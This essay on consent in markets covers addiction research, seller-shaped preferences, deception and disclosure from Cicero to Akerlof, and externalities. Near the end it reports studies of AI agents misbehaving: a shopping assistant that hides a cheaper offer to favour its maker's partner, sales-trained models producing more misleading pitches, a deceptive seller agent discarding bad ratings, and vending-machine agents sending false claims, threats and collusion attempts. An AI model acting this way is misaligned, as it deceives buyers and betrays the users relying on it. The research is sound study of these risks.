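Researchers can measure habits and self-control more precisely with phones than with surveys of smokers. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate random assignment, some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits, which most of them couldn't immediately override.

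The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as one would expect if using the apps is a habit.

Participants' use of the limits revealed a problem with self-control. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, they would give up $4.20 to have the limit-setting tool for three weeks. In Becker and Murphy's model, nobody would pay for this tool, because a person who plans consistently has no reason to restrict their own later choices.

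Participants also learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone with the foresight that Becker and Murphy assume would have started cutting back immediately, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they seem to have known about the habit, but they did only about 12 percent of the early cutting back that full foresight implies.

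Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and is an average across very different people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The participants were volunteers, all 18 or older, studied during the pandemic. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a tool that people have to find in their phone's settings would probably reduce use less.

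The harm looks modest, and people can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. The bonus raised an index of overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness or depression. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

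### A product that its users wish didn't exist

Those estimates of what a platform is worth may be misleading. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial reason to answer honestly. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers counted the harm a platform does to people who stay off it, the benefit became a loss. An earlier version of the paper reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

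Suppose a student rates her social life at 0 if nobody uses an app, −2 if everyone does, and −6 if everyone except her does. When her friends are on the app, she gains 4 by joining, so she joins. But she and her friends would each be 2 better off if the app disappeared. Her consent shows only that joining is better for her than being left out. This is true even if she has perfect self-control and never uses the app for longer than she planned.

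Students may depend on their friends' company more than older people do, so this result may not apply to every user. The two problems can also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues point out in their brief that someone who overuses an app makes it harder for friends to stay away, and those friends then form habits of their own.

### Whether addicts just prefer their addiction

The economist Bryan Caplan denies that addicts are unable to stop. He uses a "gun-to-the-head test" to separate preferences from constraints. If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, the alcoholic could have stopped all along but preferred to drink. A person with Parkinson's disease can't stop a tremor even at gunpoint, so the tremor is a constraint. On this view, addicts who say "I want to quit" may just be trying to avoid other people's disapproval.

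The test may well show that most addicts could stop. But the present-biased buyer would pass it too, since a fine of 2 would prevent the purchase. This buyer has one preference the day before and a different one on the day, and the test can't show which of them a seller should respect. If a gunman made a smoker and a jogger give up their habits for a year, the jogger would probably be furious and go for a run as soon as the gunman left, but the smoker might be grateful.

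Caplan's suspicion about what people say is reasonable. In the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Thomas Firey reports a similar point by the economist Kip Viscusi, that few smokers use quitting programmes even when they have easy access to them. But the phone experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants gave up money for the limits and lived with them for weeks.

### Paternalism and regret

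Firey himself objects that internality taxes are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. He gives three reasons to ignore the wishes of a smoker's future self. First, that self may never exist, since the smoker could die in a car crash next year. Second, it may not know best. Firey now wishes he had put his college beer money into index funds, but he doubts that staying in his room reading the investment pages would have been a better life. Third, he argues that even a wiser future self has no right to overrule the present one.

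The beer example is a good argument against relying on regret. Suppose a party gives a guest a benefit of 12 tonight and a harm of 10 tomorrow from tiredness. The guest would have chosen to go even if asked a week earlier. The next morning only the tiredness remains, so the guest may well regret going, even though the host has done nothing wrong. The product with a benefit of 6 and a harm of 10 is different because the buyer would have refused it in advance.

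This also weakens Firey's first two reasons, because Gruber and Köszegi can appeal to what smokers would choose today for tomorrow. Those smokers exist already, and they can allow for the chance of an early death. The third reason is stronger, because a tax also falls on people who smoke exactly as much as they planned to, and they can fairly object to paying for someone else's weak will. A time limit that people choose for themselves avoids this objection, though it won't help anyone who doesn't notice the problem.

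The charge of paternalism applies to governments, however, and sellers can't use it to excuse themselves. Someone who opposes every tax on gambling can still despise a casino that mails free chips to people who have asked it to ban them. Unlike a baker who unknowingly sells a cake to a stranger on a diet, the casino knows what these customers decided in a calmer moment and is spending money to undo that decision.

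Many product designs fall between the baker and the casino. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features from addictive ones, which users would rather not have if they could choose in advance. Both kinds increase the time people spend on an app, so a company that tests designs only by how long people stay can't tell which kind it has built.

In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* According to Allcott and colleagues, this was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. They say courts and lawmakers would benefit from more research on which features are addictive and which are only entertaining.

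### Money pumps

Some buyers have preferences that conflict even at a single moment. Suppose Samantha, the collector from the first example, judges sculptures by craftsmanship, material and age, and prefers whichever of two sculptures is better on at least two of these. She ranks three of them as follows:

| Sculpture | Craftsmanship | Material | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
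| Horse | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Owl | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Samantha prefers the heron to the horse, the horse to the owl, and the owl to the heron. William offers her the horse in return for the owl, which she owns, and $10, and she accepts. He then offers the heron for the horse and $10, and finally the owl for the heron and $10. After accepting both offers, Samantha has the owl again and is $30 poorer. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump, because William can keep repeating these trades.

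Samantha agreed to each swap because she preferred what she was getting, and William gained $10 each time. By the usual standard, every swap was a Pareto improvement, yet after all three she had only lost money. The gains from trade can't be calculated, because no set of dollar values makes the heron worth more than the horse, the horse more than the owl and the owl more than the heron.

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that preferences like Samantha's are irrational. That may be so, but it doesn't excuse William if he planned all three swaps to get $30 for nothing. If he runs a shop that charges $10 for exchanges and never noticed the pattern, he has done nothing wrong. Samantha might also enjoy having a different sculpture each week, in which case she got something for her money.

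Real people would probably notice before going through the same trades a second time, and few sellers know their customers' preferences this well. The shop that sells a lock on Monday and a key on Tuesday is a more realistic money pump because it needs only a customer whose preferences change predictably.

### Wants that the seller creates

Sellers also change what people want. This isn't always bad, since most people learned to love music or good food from somebody, and that person may have been selling it. Suppose Samantha doesn't care about sculpture yet, and William has one to sell for $200. He could teach her to enjoy sculpture, or he could run an advertisement that makes her ashamed of her empty shelf. Either way, having the sculpture becomes worth $300 more to her than not having it:

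| What William does | Samantha without the sculpture | Samantha after paying $200 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$200 |
| Teaches her to enjoy sculpture | $0 | $100 |
| Makes her ashamed of her shelf | −$300 | −$200 |

After either the lesson or the advertisement, Samantha is $100 better off buying the sculpture than not buying it, so she willingly buys it. But compared with before she met William, she ends up $100 better off with the lesson and $200 worse off with the advertisement. The advertisement works much like a threat, because William profits by making it worse for her to refuse. An addictive product can also make refusing worse, because a buyer who stops using it goes through withdrawal.

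People also reduce their wants to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. These reduced wants are called adaptive preferences. Suppose a worker in a town with one employer would once have wanted an extra $50 to work on Sundays, but has given up hope of a day off and now accepts $5. If the employer spent years teaching its workers that rest is for lazy people, it helped create the low price it now pays. In the "Noxious Markets" chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, the philosopher Debra Satz objects that economists treat wants as given, when markets in media, education and care help shape them. She worries that some markets make people docile or servile, which makes it harder for them to deal with others as equals.

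Some adaptations are sensible, as when someone who fails to become a concert pianist comes to love teaching. If officials dismissed every want that hardship had shaped, they would have an excuse to ignore whatever poor people say. A better test is whether the worker would still accept $5 after learning how they came to expect so little and seeing what workers elsewhere get. But this test fails if the employer has shaped the worker so completely that nothing would change their mind.

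### Agents built to consent

*A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo's 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to its extreme. Suppose someone uses mind control to make a person perfectly happy to be a slave. Pumo thinks this is still wrong, and that creating a new being with the same wants is essentially no different. The essay mentions Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state breeds and conditions workers to love their place in society. Pumo argues that this kind of slavery avoids resistance by making sure that people who would refuse it are never born, and applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence with general abilities.

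Pumo calls this a way to "Goodhart consent", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If morality requires only that everyone says yes, a person can satisfy it by making beings who always say yes.

A defender of the consent rule might reply that nobody chooses their first wants, since evolution and parents shape them. A being that has always loved its work has no earlier wants for its maker to override. If it is glad to exist, and its maker was free not to create it, the non-worseness claim suggests that the maker did nothing wrong.

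Pumo answers by comparing the being with what it could have become. A slave with a damaged brain lacks abilities that the brain could have had, whereas a chess program has no wider potential to restrict, so using it as a tool is not wrong. This works well for brain damage but less well for a being designed from scratch with limited abilities, because it is unclear what else that being could have become. Parents also close off some of their children's possibilities whenever they choose a school or a language. The essay's introduction describes the framework as extremely speculative.

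The point about consent doesn't depend on the rest of the framework. An ordinary worker's agreement to a wage is evidence that the job suits them, because they might have refused. If a maker builds a worker to accept any wage, that worker's agreement is no evidence that the job is good for it.

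## Deceptive sales and withheld information

A seller may be able to change a buyer's beliefs even when he can't change her preferences. Suppose William carves a sculpture and tells Samantha that a famous artist made it. She would pay up to $5,000 for the artist's work but only $1,200 for William's, and she agrees to pay $4,000. When she learns the truth, she values the sculpture at only $1,200, so the trade has left her $2,800 worse off.

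Almost every defender of the consent rule condemns this sale. Samantha agreed to pay $4,000 for the artist's sculpture, not for William's. Her agreement shows only that she would have gained if William had been telling the truth, so it isn't good evidence that she did gain. But nearly every buyer has some false beliefs about a purchase, and those beliefs can't all make the sale invalid.

### Which false beliefs defeat consent

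Dougherty (2013) argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that consent fails whenever someone obtains it by deception about a deal-breaker. A deal-breaker is a feature that would make you unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead, not just one you would dislike. Suppose you let a friend dye your hair chestnut brown, and the friend secretly uses pink dye. You have many specific rights over your body, and you gave up only the right not to have your hair dyed chestnut.

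Dougherty's main subject is sex. Many people think that impersonating someone's husband to get sex is a terrible wrong, but that lying about one's job to get it is a minor one. They usually defend this view by separating the core features of an encounter from peripheral ones. Dougherty objects that they are then deciding for other people which of their reasons matter. The same objection applies to sales. If a vegan refuses to own a chair made with animal glue, a seller who lies about the glue can't defend the sale by pointing out that the chair is just as comfortable.

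Others take a narrower view. *Not What I Agreed To* argues that people may keep some things private from a sexual partner, even deal-breakers, and focuses on what the partner actually agreed to. *Consent and Deception* defends treating some deceptions as more serious than others, in sex and elsewhere.

Haggling is a problem for the deal-breaker view. Suppose William truthfully says that he carved the sculpture himself, but falsely says that he won't take less than $1,100, and Samantha pays that price. If she had known he would take $1,000, she would have refused and offered $1,050, so the truth would have broken the deal. Yet few people think she can demand her money back. Dougherty notes in *Deception and Consent* that buyers and sellers may disguise their interests in this way, and that sellers may exaggerate a little when they praise their goods.

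One reply is that William's lowest price isn't a feature of the sculpture, but this requires deciding which facts are about the thing for sale, which is much like separating core features from peripheral ones. A better reply is that experienced hagglers are rarely deceived by each other's "final" offers because they don't believe them. This excuse is weaker when the buyer is a tourist who has never haggled before.

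The deal-breaker view is also easier to accept for sales than for sex, because people can often undo a sale. Samantha could return the sculpture and get her money back even if William's lie was fairly trivial. We can then judge whether a deal should stand separately from how badly the liar behaved.

William might also have sincerely but mistakenly believed that the artist carved the sculpture. Dougherty's survey distinguishes theories based on the other party's duties from those based on what the person consenting must know. Under the first kind, Samantha has no complaint about deception, because William broke no duty not to deceive. Under the second, her consent may still be invalid, because she was as wrong about what she was buying as if he had lied.

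### Lies, misleading truths, silence and design

Suppose the owner of a used car knows that its gearbox is about to fail. There are several ways to keep a buyer from finding out:

- Lie, and say that the gearbox is new.
- Say truthfully that a mechanic checked the gearbox last month, but leave out what the mechanic found.
- Say nothing and hope the buyer doesn't ask.
- Sell the car through a website that puts the mechanic's report six screens away from a large "Buy now" button.

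If a failing gearbox is a deal-breaker, a buyer misled by the owner's true statement has no more agreed to buy this car than if the owner had lied. Some people think that misleading someone with a true statement is better than lying, because the listener draws the false conclusion, but the owner mentioned the mechanic precisely so that the buyer would draw it.

Silence is harder to judge. Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which excludes merely letting someone keep a false belief. But silence can also cause a false belief. If everyone expects sellers to mention serious faults, a seller who mentions none has in effect told the buyer that there are none.

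A website can steer buyers without making them believe anything false. Designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make are known as dark patterns. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested them on nearly 2,000 American adults. During what looked like a survey about privacy, participants were offered a data protection plan that would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline, and 11 percent accepted. A second group saw a "recommended" button for accepting and had to click through extra screens to decline, and 26 percent accepted. A third group also had to sit through pages of information with a countdown timer and answer a confusingly worded question, and 42 percent accepted.

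The confusing question may have tricked some people in the third group into accepting by accident. The second group's result is a bigger problem for the consent rule, because its members could read the terms and decline, yet more than twice as many accepted. If a few extra clicks can change so many answers, a yes is weak evidence that the plan is worth its price. But the participants had little at stake in the survey and might have been more careful when buying a car.

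### The corn merchant at Rhodes

The classic case of a seller withholding information comes from Cicero's *On Duties*, written in 44 BC. A merchant brings corn from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. He knows that other ships full of corn are on their way, but the Rhodians don't. If he tells them, the price will fall. Cicero asks whether an honest man may keep quiet.

Cicero presents the question of what a seller must disclose as a debate between two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon says that a seller must disclose defects where the law requires it and must not lie, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He argues that not telling people something is different from concealing it from them, and that if people had to share everything useful, they might as well give their goods away. His pupil Antipater replies that people have a duty to serve one another's interests, so the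 seller must speak up. Cicero agrees with Antipater. He thinks it is crafty and dishonest to keep others ignorant for one's own profit when they would want to know.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that a seller doesn't force anyone to buy, so a careless buyer has only himself to blame. He accepts this for obvious faults. The owner of a one-eyed horse needn't point out the missing eye, as long as the price is low enough. But a buyer can't judge a defect he can't see, and according to a summary by the Catholic Treasury Network, Aquinas considers it fraudulent to sell goods with hidden, undeclared defects. A seller who didn't know about the defect does nothing wrong but owes compensation after finding out, so William would have to repay Samantha if he had made an honest mistake about the artist.

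Aquinas is more lenient than Cicero towards a merchant who sells corn without revealing that other ships are bringing more. A defect makes a thing worth less now, he argues, whereas the ships will make corn worth less later. The merchant therefore does no injustice by selling at today's price and keeping quiet, though Aquinas thinks it would be more virtuous to speak up or charge less. Early modern theologians also sided with the merchant, on the grounds that the coming ships are not a defect in the corn.

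This distinction works for a family that needs bread tonight, but not for one that spends its savings on six months' supply. That family pays so much only because it doesn't know about the ships, and the news would certainly be a deal-breaker. Still, the merchant didn't cause its false belief. To condemn him, one has to think, as Antipater did, that he has a duty to help the Rhodians as well as a duty not to deceive them.

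### Paying people to find things out

The US Supreme Court heard a similar case in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). During the War of 1812, a British blockade kept tobacco prices in New Orleans low. Early one morning in February 1815, a merchant named Hector Organ learned that the war was over. He bought 111 large barrels of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm before the news became public. One of the sellers asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently kept quiet. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent, and the firm took the tobacco back.

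Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a buyer didn't have to volunteer such news if both sides had equal access to it. But he added that neither side may say or do anything to impose on the other, and the Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so. Organ looks worse than the merchant at Rhodes because he was asked directly. Someone who asks whether there is any news, and sees the other person carry on with the deal, will naturally conclude that there isn't.

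The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave the best-known defence of withholding information in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). Suppose a company spends $50,000 studying farmland and finds a farm with valuable ore under it. If the company had to tell the farmer, he would raise his price and the company might never recover the $50,000. Companies would then stop looking for ore. Kronman therefore thinks people who deliberately invest in acquiring information should be able to profit from it. People who learn something by chance don't need this reward. A homeowner discovers termites just by living in the house, so homeowners would still find them if they had to tell buyers.

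Organ seems to have heard about the peace through acquaintances, without paying to find out. Kronman answers that courts can't easily check how each person learned something and do better with one rule for each kind of information.

A bigger problem is that some information isn't worth paying for. The ore is useful only if someone finds it, but news of the peace would have reached New Orleans within hours anyway. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that people can make a lot of money by learning something slightly before everyone else, even if society gains almost nothing. Merchants who spent money racing each other for such news would waste it, much like detectives who dig up secrets for blackmail. So Kronman's argument supports the mining company much better than it supports Organ. It also supports the merchant at Rhodes only to a limited extent, because the famine price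 already rewards him for bringing corn quickly.

Some people have a duty to disclose because they are acting for the buyer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an AI shopping assistant whose user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget but never hears about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break the legal duty of loyalty. The seller had no duty to mention a cheaper rival, but the user was relying on the assistant to look for one.

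### How distrust destroys honest trade

Hidden information can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. The economist George Akerlof showed this in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper named after the American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose that owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and that buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car should be sold. But only the owners know how good their cars are, so all the cars have to sell at the same price.

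At a price of $10,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average owner values their car at $5,000, so the average car is worth $7,500 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners with cars worth more than that to them leave the market, and the cars that remain are worse:

| Price | Average value to owners willing to sell | Average value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
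| $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| $7,500 | $3,750 | $5,625 |
| $5,625 | $2,813 | $4,219 |
| Any price p | 0.5p | 0.75p |

At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell. Owners and buyers together miss out on an average gain of $2,500 per car. Cars would sell if buyers valued them at least twice as much as owners do, because the average car on offer would then be worth at least its price to a buyer.

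Nobody in this example has lied, but an owner who truthfully says "this is a great car" can't be more convincing than one who says it about a wreck. Lies therefore hurt honest sellers as well as the buyers who fall for them, and give honest sellers good reason to want the law to punish fraud.

Sellers can also offer proof. If a cheap inspection reveals a car's quality, owners of the best cars will pay for one. Buyers then expect less of the cars without an inspection, so owners of the next best cars get one too. Eventually buyers can infer that a car without an inspection report is probably bad. Sellers can't fool buyers by staying silent if proof is cheap and buyers notice when it is missing.

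### Whether moral traders can do without proof

Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies what happens if traders have moral preferences. Before learning who will be the buyer and who the seller, each of two traders chooses what to charge as a seller and the most to pay as a buyer. Each then maximises

(1 − κ) × (own expected gain) + κ × (own expected gain if the other trader made the same choices)

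A trader's κ is 0 if they are selfish and 1 if they are fully Kantian, a term that refers to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

Suppose every car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and good cars are common enough that an average car is worth at least as much to the buyer as the owner of a good car would accept. Selfish traders may still end up selling only bad cars, or none. But if both traders have any degree of moral concern κ between 0 and 1, however small, the only stable outcome is that all cars sell. This result is probably fragile. Tiny moral concerns are enough because traders can satisfy them while giving up almost nothing, and real traders may have other small motives that oppose them. If good cars are too rare, the model has no stable outcome in which traders settle on definite prices.

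Stronger morals are needed when some cars shouldn't be sold at all. Suppose a good car is worth $4,000 to its owner and $8,000 to a buyer, while a bad one is worth $2,000 to its owner and $1,000 to a buyer. At a price of $4,000, the owner of a bad car gains $2,000 by selling it, but the sale destroys $1,000 of value. The owner will decline to sell only if κ × 1,000 is at least (1 − κ) × 2,000, so κ must be at least two thirds.

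Complete devotion to the principle can also prevent a beneficial trade, even when both traders know everything about the car. Suppose it is worth $1,000 to whoever sells it and $2,000 to whoever buys it. Ada would charge $1,800 and pay up to $1,900, while Ben would charge $1,100 and pay up to $1,200. Each would be willing to pay the price they would charge, so if both are fully Kantian, neither sees a reason to change. But if Ada turns out to be the seller, Ben won't pay her $1,800, and they miss a gain of $1,000. A trader who cares even slightly about what happens would adjust to the other's price.

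This model is about people who decline to profit from what they know. Its traders never say anything to each other, so it doesn't show what a commitment to honesty would achieve.

### Truthful information that serves the seller

A seller may be able to take advantage of a buyer while telling the truth and hiding nothing. *Exploitative informing* gives the example of a judge who hears weekly claims by a company, BigFarm, that it owns the land of various small farms. BigFarm is right 30 percent of the time, and the judge rules for it only if its claim is at least 50 percent likely to be true, so without more evidence BigFarm would always lose.

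BigFarm offers to run a test, explains exactly how it works and promises to report every result. Out of 100 cases, BigFarm owns the land in 30. The test is positive in all 30 of those cases and in 30 of the other 70. A positive result therefore makes BigFarm's claim 50 percent likely, which is enough for the judge to rule for it, so BigFarm wins 60 cases although it owns the land in only 30.

| In 100 cases | Without the test | With the test |
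|---|---|---|
| BigFarm wins | 0 | 60 |
| BigFarm wrongly loses | 30 | 0 |
| A small farm wrongly loses | 0 | 30 |
| The judge is right | 70 | 70 |

The judge has no false beliefs, so the deal-breaker view can't explain what BigFarm does wrong. *Exploitative informing* argues that BigFarm exploits its power to choose which evidence the judge sees, and keeps the whole benefit for itself. The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but all of them now hurt the small farms.

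A car dealer can use the same trick. If 30 of the dealer's 100 cars are good, the dealer can choose an inspection that passes all 30 and also 30 of the bad ones. Half the cars that pass are then good, so a buyer who requires at least an even chance of getting a good car will buy any of them, but on average gains nothing from the inspection.

A buyer who can commit to a stricter rule may do better, even though ignoring the inspection seems irrational given the standard theorem that free information can't lower the expected value of a person's decisions. If the dealer knows that the buyer won't take a car unless it is 90 percent likely to be good, the dealer's best inspection passes the 30 good cars and only about three bad ones. The judge may not have this option, because the law sets the standard of proof.

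### Experiments with AI sellers

Competition can reward deception even if nobody sets out to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. Another model played 20 different customers and chose between pairs of pitches. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning pitches, and in one version also on the customers' comments. They used a further model to check new pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

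| Model and training | Sales contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misleading pitches became more common in every case, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. But such pitches remained rare, and lying doesn't seem to have won the sales. Qwen's misleading pitches increased the most under the training that improved its sales the least. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but these figures come from different versions of Llama's training. When real people compared Llama's pitches, they preferred the trained model's 56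 percent of the time, so the gains in selling weren't limited to simulated customers.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built a used-car market with 12 AI buyers and 12 seller accounts. A single deceiver ran three, six or nine of the accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and when an account's rating fell too low, the deceiver replaced the account with a new one that started with a good rating. The deceiver got less than 5 percent of all revenue with three accounts, and with nine it got 10 to 17 percent, depending on the buyers' model. Purchases fell from about ten per round to six.

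This looks like what Akerlof described, since buyers became more cautious as bad cars became more common. But the market with nine fake accounts also had only three honest sellers left, which may explain part of the fall. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times. In the market with six fake accounts, telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent. Ratings are supposed to make honesty profitable, and they work much less well if a cheat can discard a bad reputation for free.

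AI traders also make false statements without being told to. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI models that ran competing vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations of one simulated year each. They classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and attempts at collusion. About 65 percent of those contained false factual claims. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the other business had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock. The link with stock was weaker when other AI models classified the emails.

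Many of these false claims may not have been lies. Most were about past events, including 137 about payments, which the senders could have checked in their bank records. The main classifier checked the reasoning summaries for 131 emails with false claims and found no clear intention to deceive in any of them. However, the summaries leave things out, and for 69 emails that had seemed innocent, they showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. If a shopkeeper ships goods because a rival wrongly says it has paid, the rival's intentions affect whether it deserves blame, but it owes the shopkeeper the money either way.

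## Costs to people who are not party to the deal

A sale can be honest and free of threats, leave both sides better off, and still hurt somebody else. Suppose Samantha pays William $1,100 for the sculpture and stands it in front of a neighbour's only window. She and William gain $100 each, but the neighbour would have paid $300 to keep the light. Their agreement is good evidence that they both gained, because either of them could have refused, but it is no evidence about the neighbour, who had no chance to refuse. It also didn't give Samantha permission to block his light, because neither she nor William had the right to grant that.

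Requiring the consent of everyone a deal affects would block almost all trade. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, a delivery van exposes every pedestrian on its route to a tiny risk, and whoever buys the last house on a street disappoints the other bidders. If all of these people had to consent, opening a shop would take thousands of negotiations, and any one person could stop it.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

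This is a serious problem for Nozick, who thinks of rights as boundaries that other people may not cross without permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers letting people cross a boundary first and pay for the damage afterwards. He objects that a payment covering only the loss gives the whole gain to the person who crossed. Someone who takes the sculpture from William's workshop and leaves $1,000 has fully compensated him, but has also taken away his chance to bargain for some of the $200. Nozick also worries that if people could break each other's arms for a fixed fee, everyone would be afraid, and nobody would compensate the people who had been afraid but whose arms were never broken.

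Almost anything a person does has some chance of hurting someone, so a ban on imposing any risk without permission would be unbearable. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, how large a risk is too large. He allows activities such as air travel if their benefits are large enough to cover the harm they do and the people they harm receive compensation. An airport might have to pay for soundproofing nearby houses, for example. He also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation. If they stop someone with epilepsy from driving, they must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, but they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

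This is sensible, but it gives up much of the consent rule. A family under the flight path can't refuse the noise, and a court or official has to guess what quiet is worth to them.

### Coase on bargaining over harm

Perhaps the people who suffer a harm can bargain over it themselves. Economists used to assume that a factory should pay for the damage its smoke does, or pay a tax equal to it. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that this ignores the fact that protecting the neighbours also harms the factory.

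Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. Suppose it would earn the rancher only $2. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the third steer isn't worth keeping. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer the rancher $2.50 to give it up, and the rancher will accept. If the steer would earn $4, the rancher keeps it in both cases. So the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

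Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, and the same one whoever held the right at the start. According to *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020), the standard proof assumes that both sides are rational and know what the harm and its prevention are worth to each other. It also assumes that their wealth doesn't affect how much of the harm they choose, and that they don't value a right more just because they already have it.

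Suppose a mill would gain 100 by running and its smoke would harm one neighbour. The table assumes that they split any gains from a deal equally:

| Harm to the neighbour | Who has the right | What happens | Mill's gain | Neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Neighbour may stop the mill | Mill runs and pays 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | Mill may run | Mill runs and pays nothing | 100 | −60 |
| 150 | Neighbour may stop the mill | Mill stays shut | 0 | 0 |
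| 150 | Mill may run | Neighbour pays 125 to shut it | 125 | −125 |

The mill runs when it gains more than the neighbour loses, whoever has the right. But the neighbour is worse off in the last row, where he pays 125 for air that he breathes for free in the row above. Whether this is a fair price or something close to extortion depends on who ought to have had the right, which the theorem doesn't determine.

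Coase also noticed that a rancher might buy extra cattle just so the farmer would pay to have them removed. He set this aside because it wouldn't change the size of the herd in the long run. The tactic still matters morally, because it is just like planning a hideous building to sell the promise not to build it.

Even the claim about efficiency can fail when one party is poor, because the outcome may then depend on who holds the right. Suppose the neighbour wouldn't accept less than 150 to put up with the smoke, but has only 20 to spend. If he has a veto, the mill stays shut. If the mill has the right to run, he can't pay the 100 it would need to stop, so it runs.

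### A thousand neighbours

The problem is worse when the same harm falls on many people. Suppose the smoke costs each of 1,000 neighbours 0.06, which still adds up to 60, and each of them has a veto. The mill could pay everyone 0.08 and keep 20. But if 999 of them have agreed to accept 0.06 as long as everybody signs, the mill would owe them 59.94 and have 40.06 left. The last neighbour can demand nearly all of that, despite losing only 0.06 from the smoke. If the mill has already paid the others and can't get its money back, the last neighbour can demand nearly 100.

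Everyone would therefore like to sign last. If just ten people hold out for 5 each, the mill has to pay 109.40 in total and the deal collapses, even though it could have left everybody better off. The mill can't safely assume that all ten are greedy, because one of them may have asthma and really lose 5. A law that let the mill run after paying everyone 0.06 would stop people from holding out, but it would also override the objection of anyone with asthma.

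Now suppose the mill has the right to run and the smoke costs each neighbour 0.15, or 150 altogether. If everyone paid 0.11, the mill would get 110 for stopping and each neighbour would be 0.04 better off. But a neighbour who pays nothing while the others pay enough is 0.15 better off. One person's 0.11 will rarely decide whether the mill stops, so each prefers to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. If they all do this, the mill keeps running.

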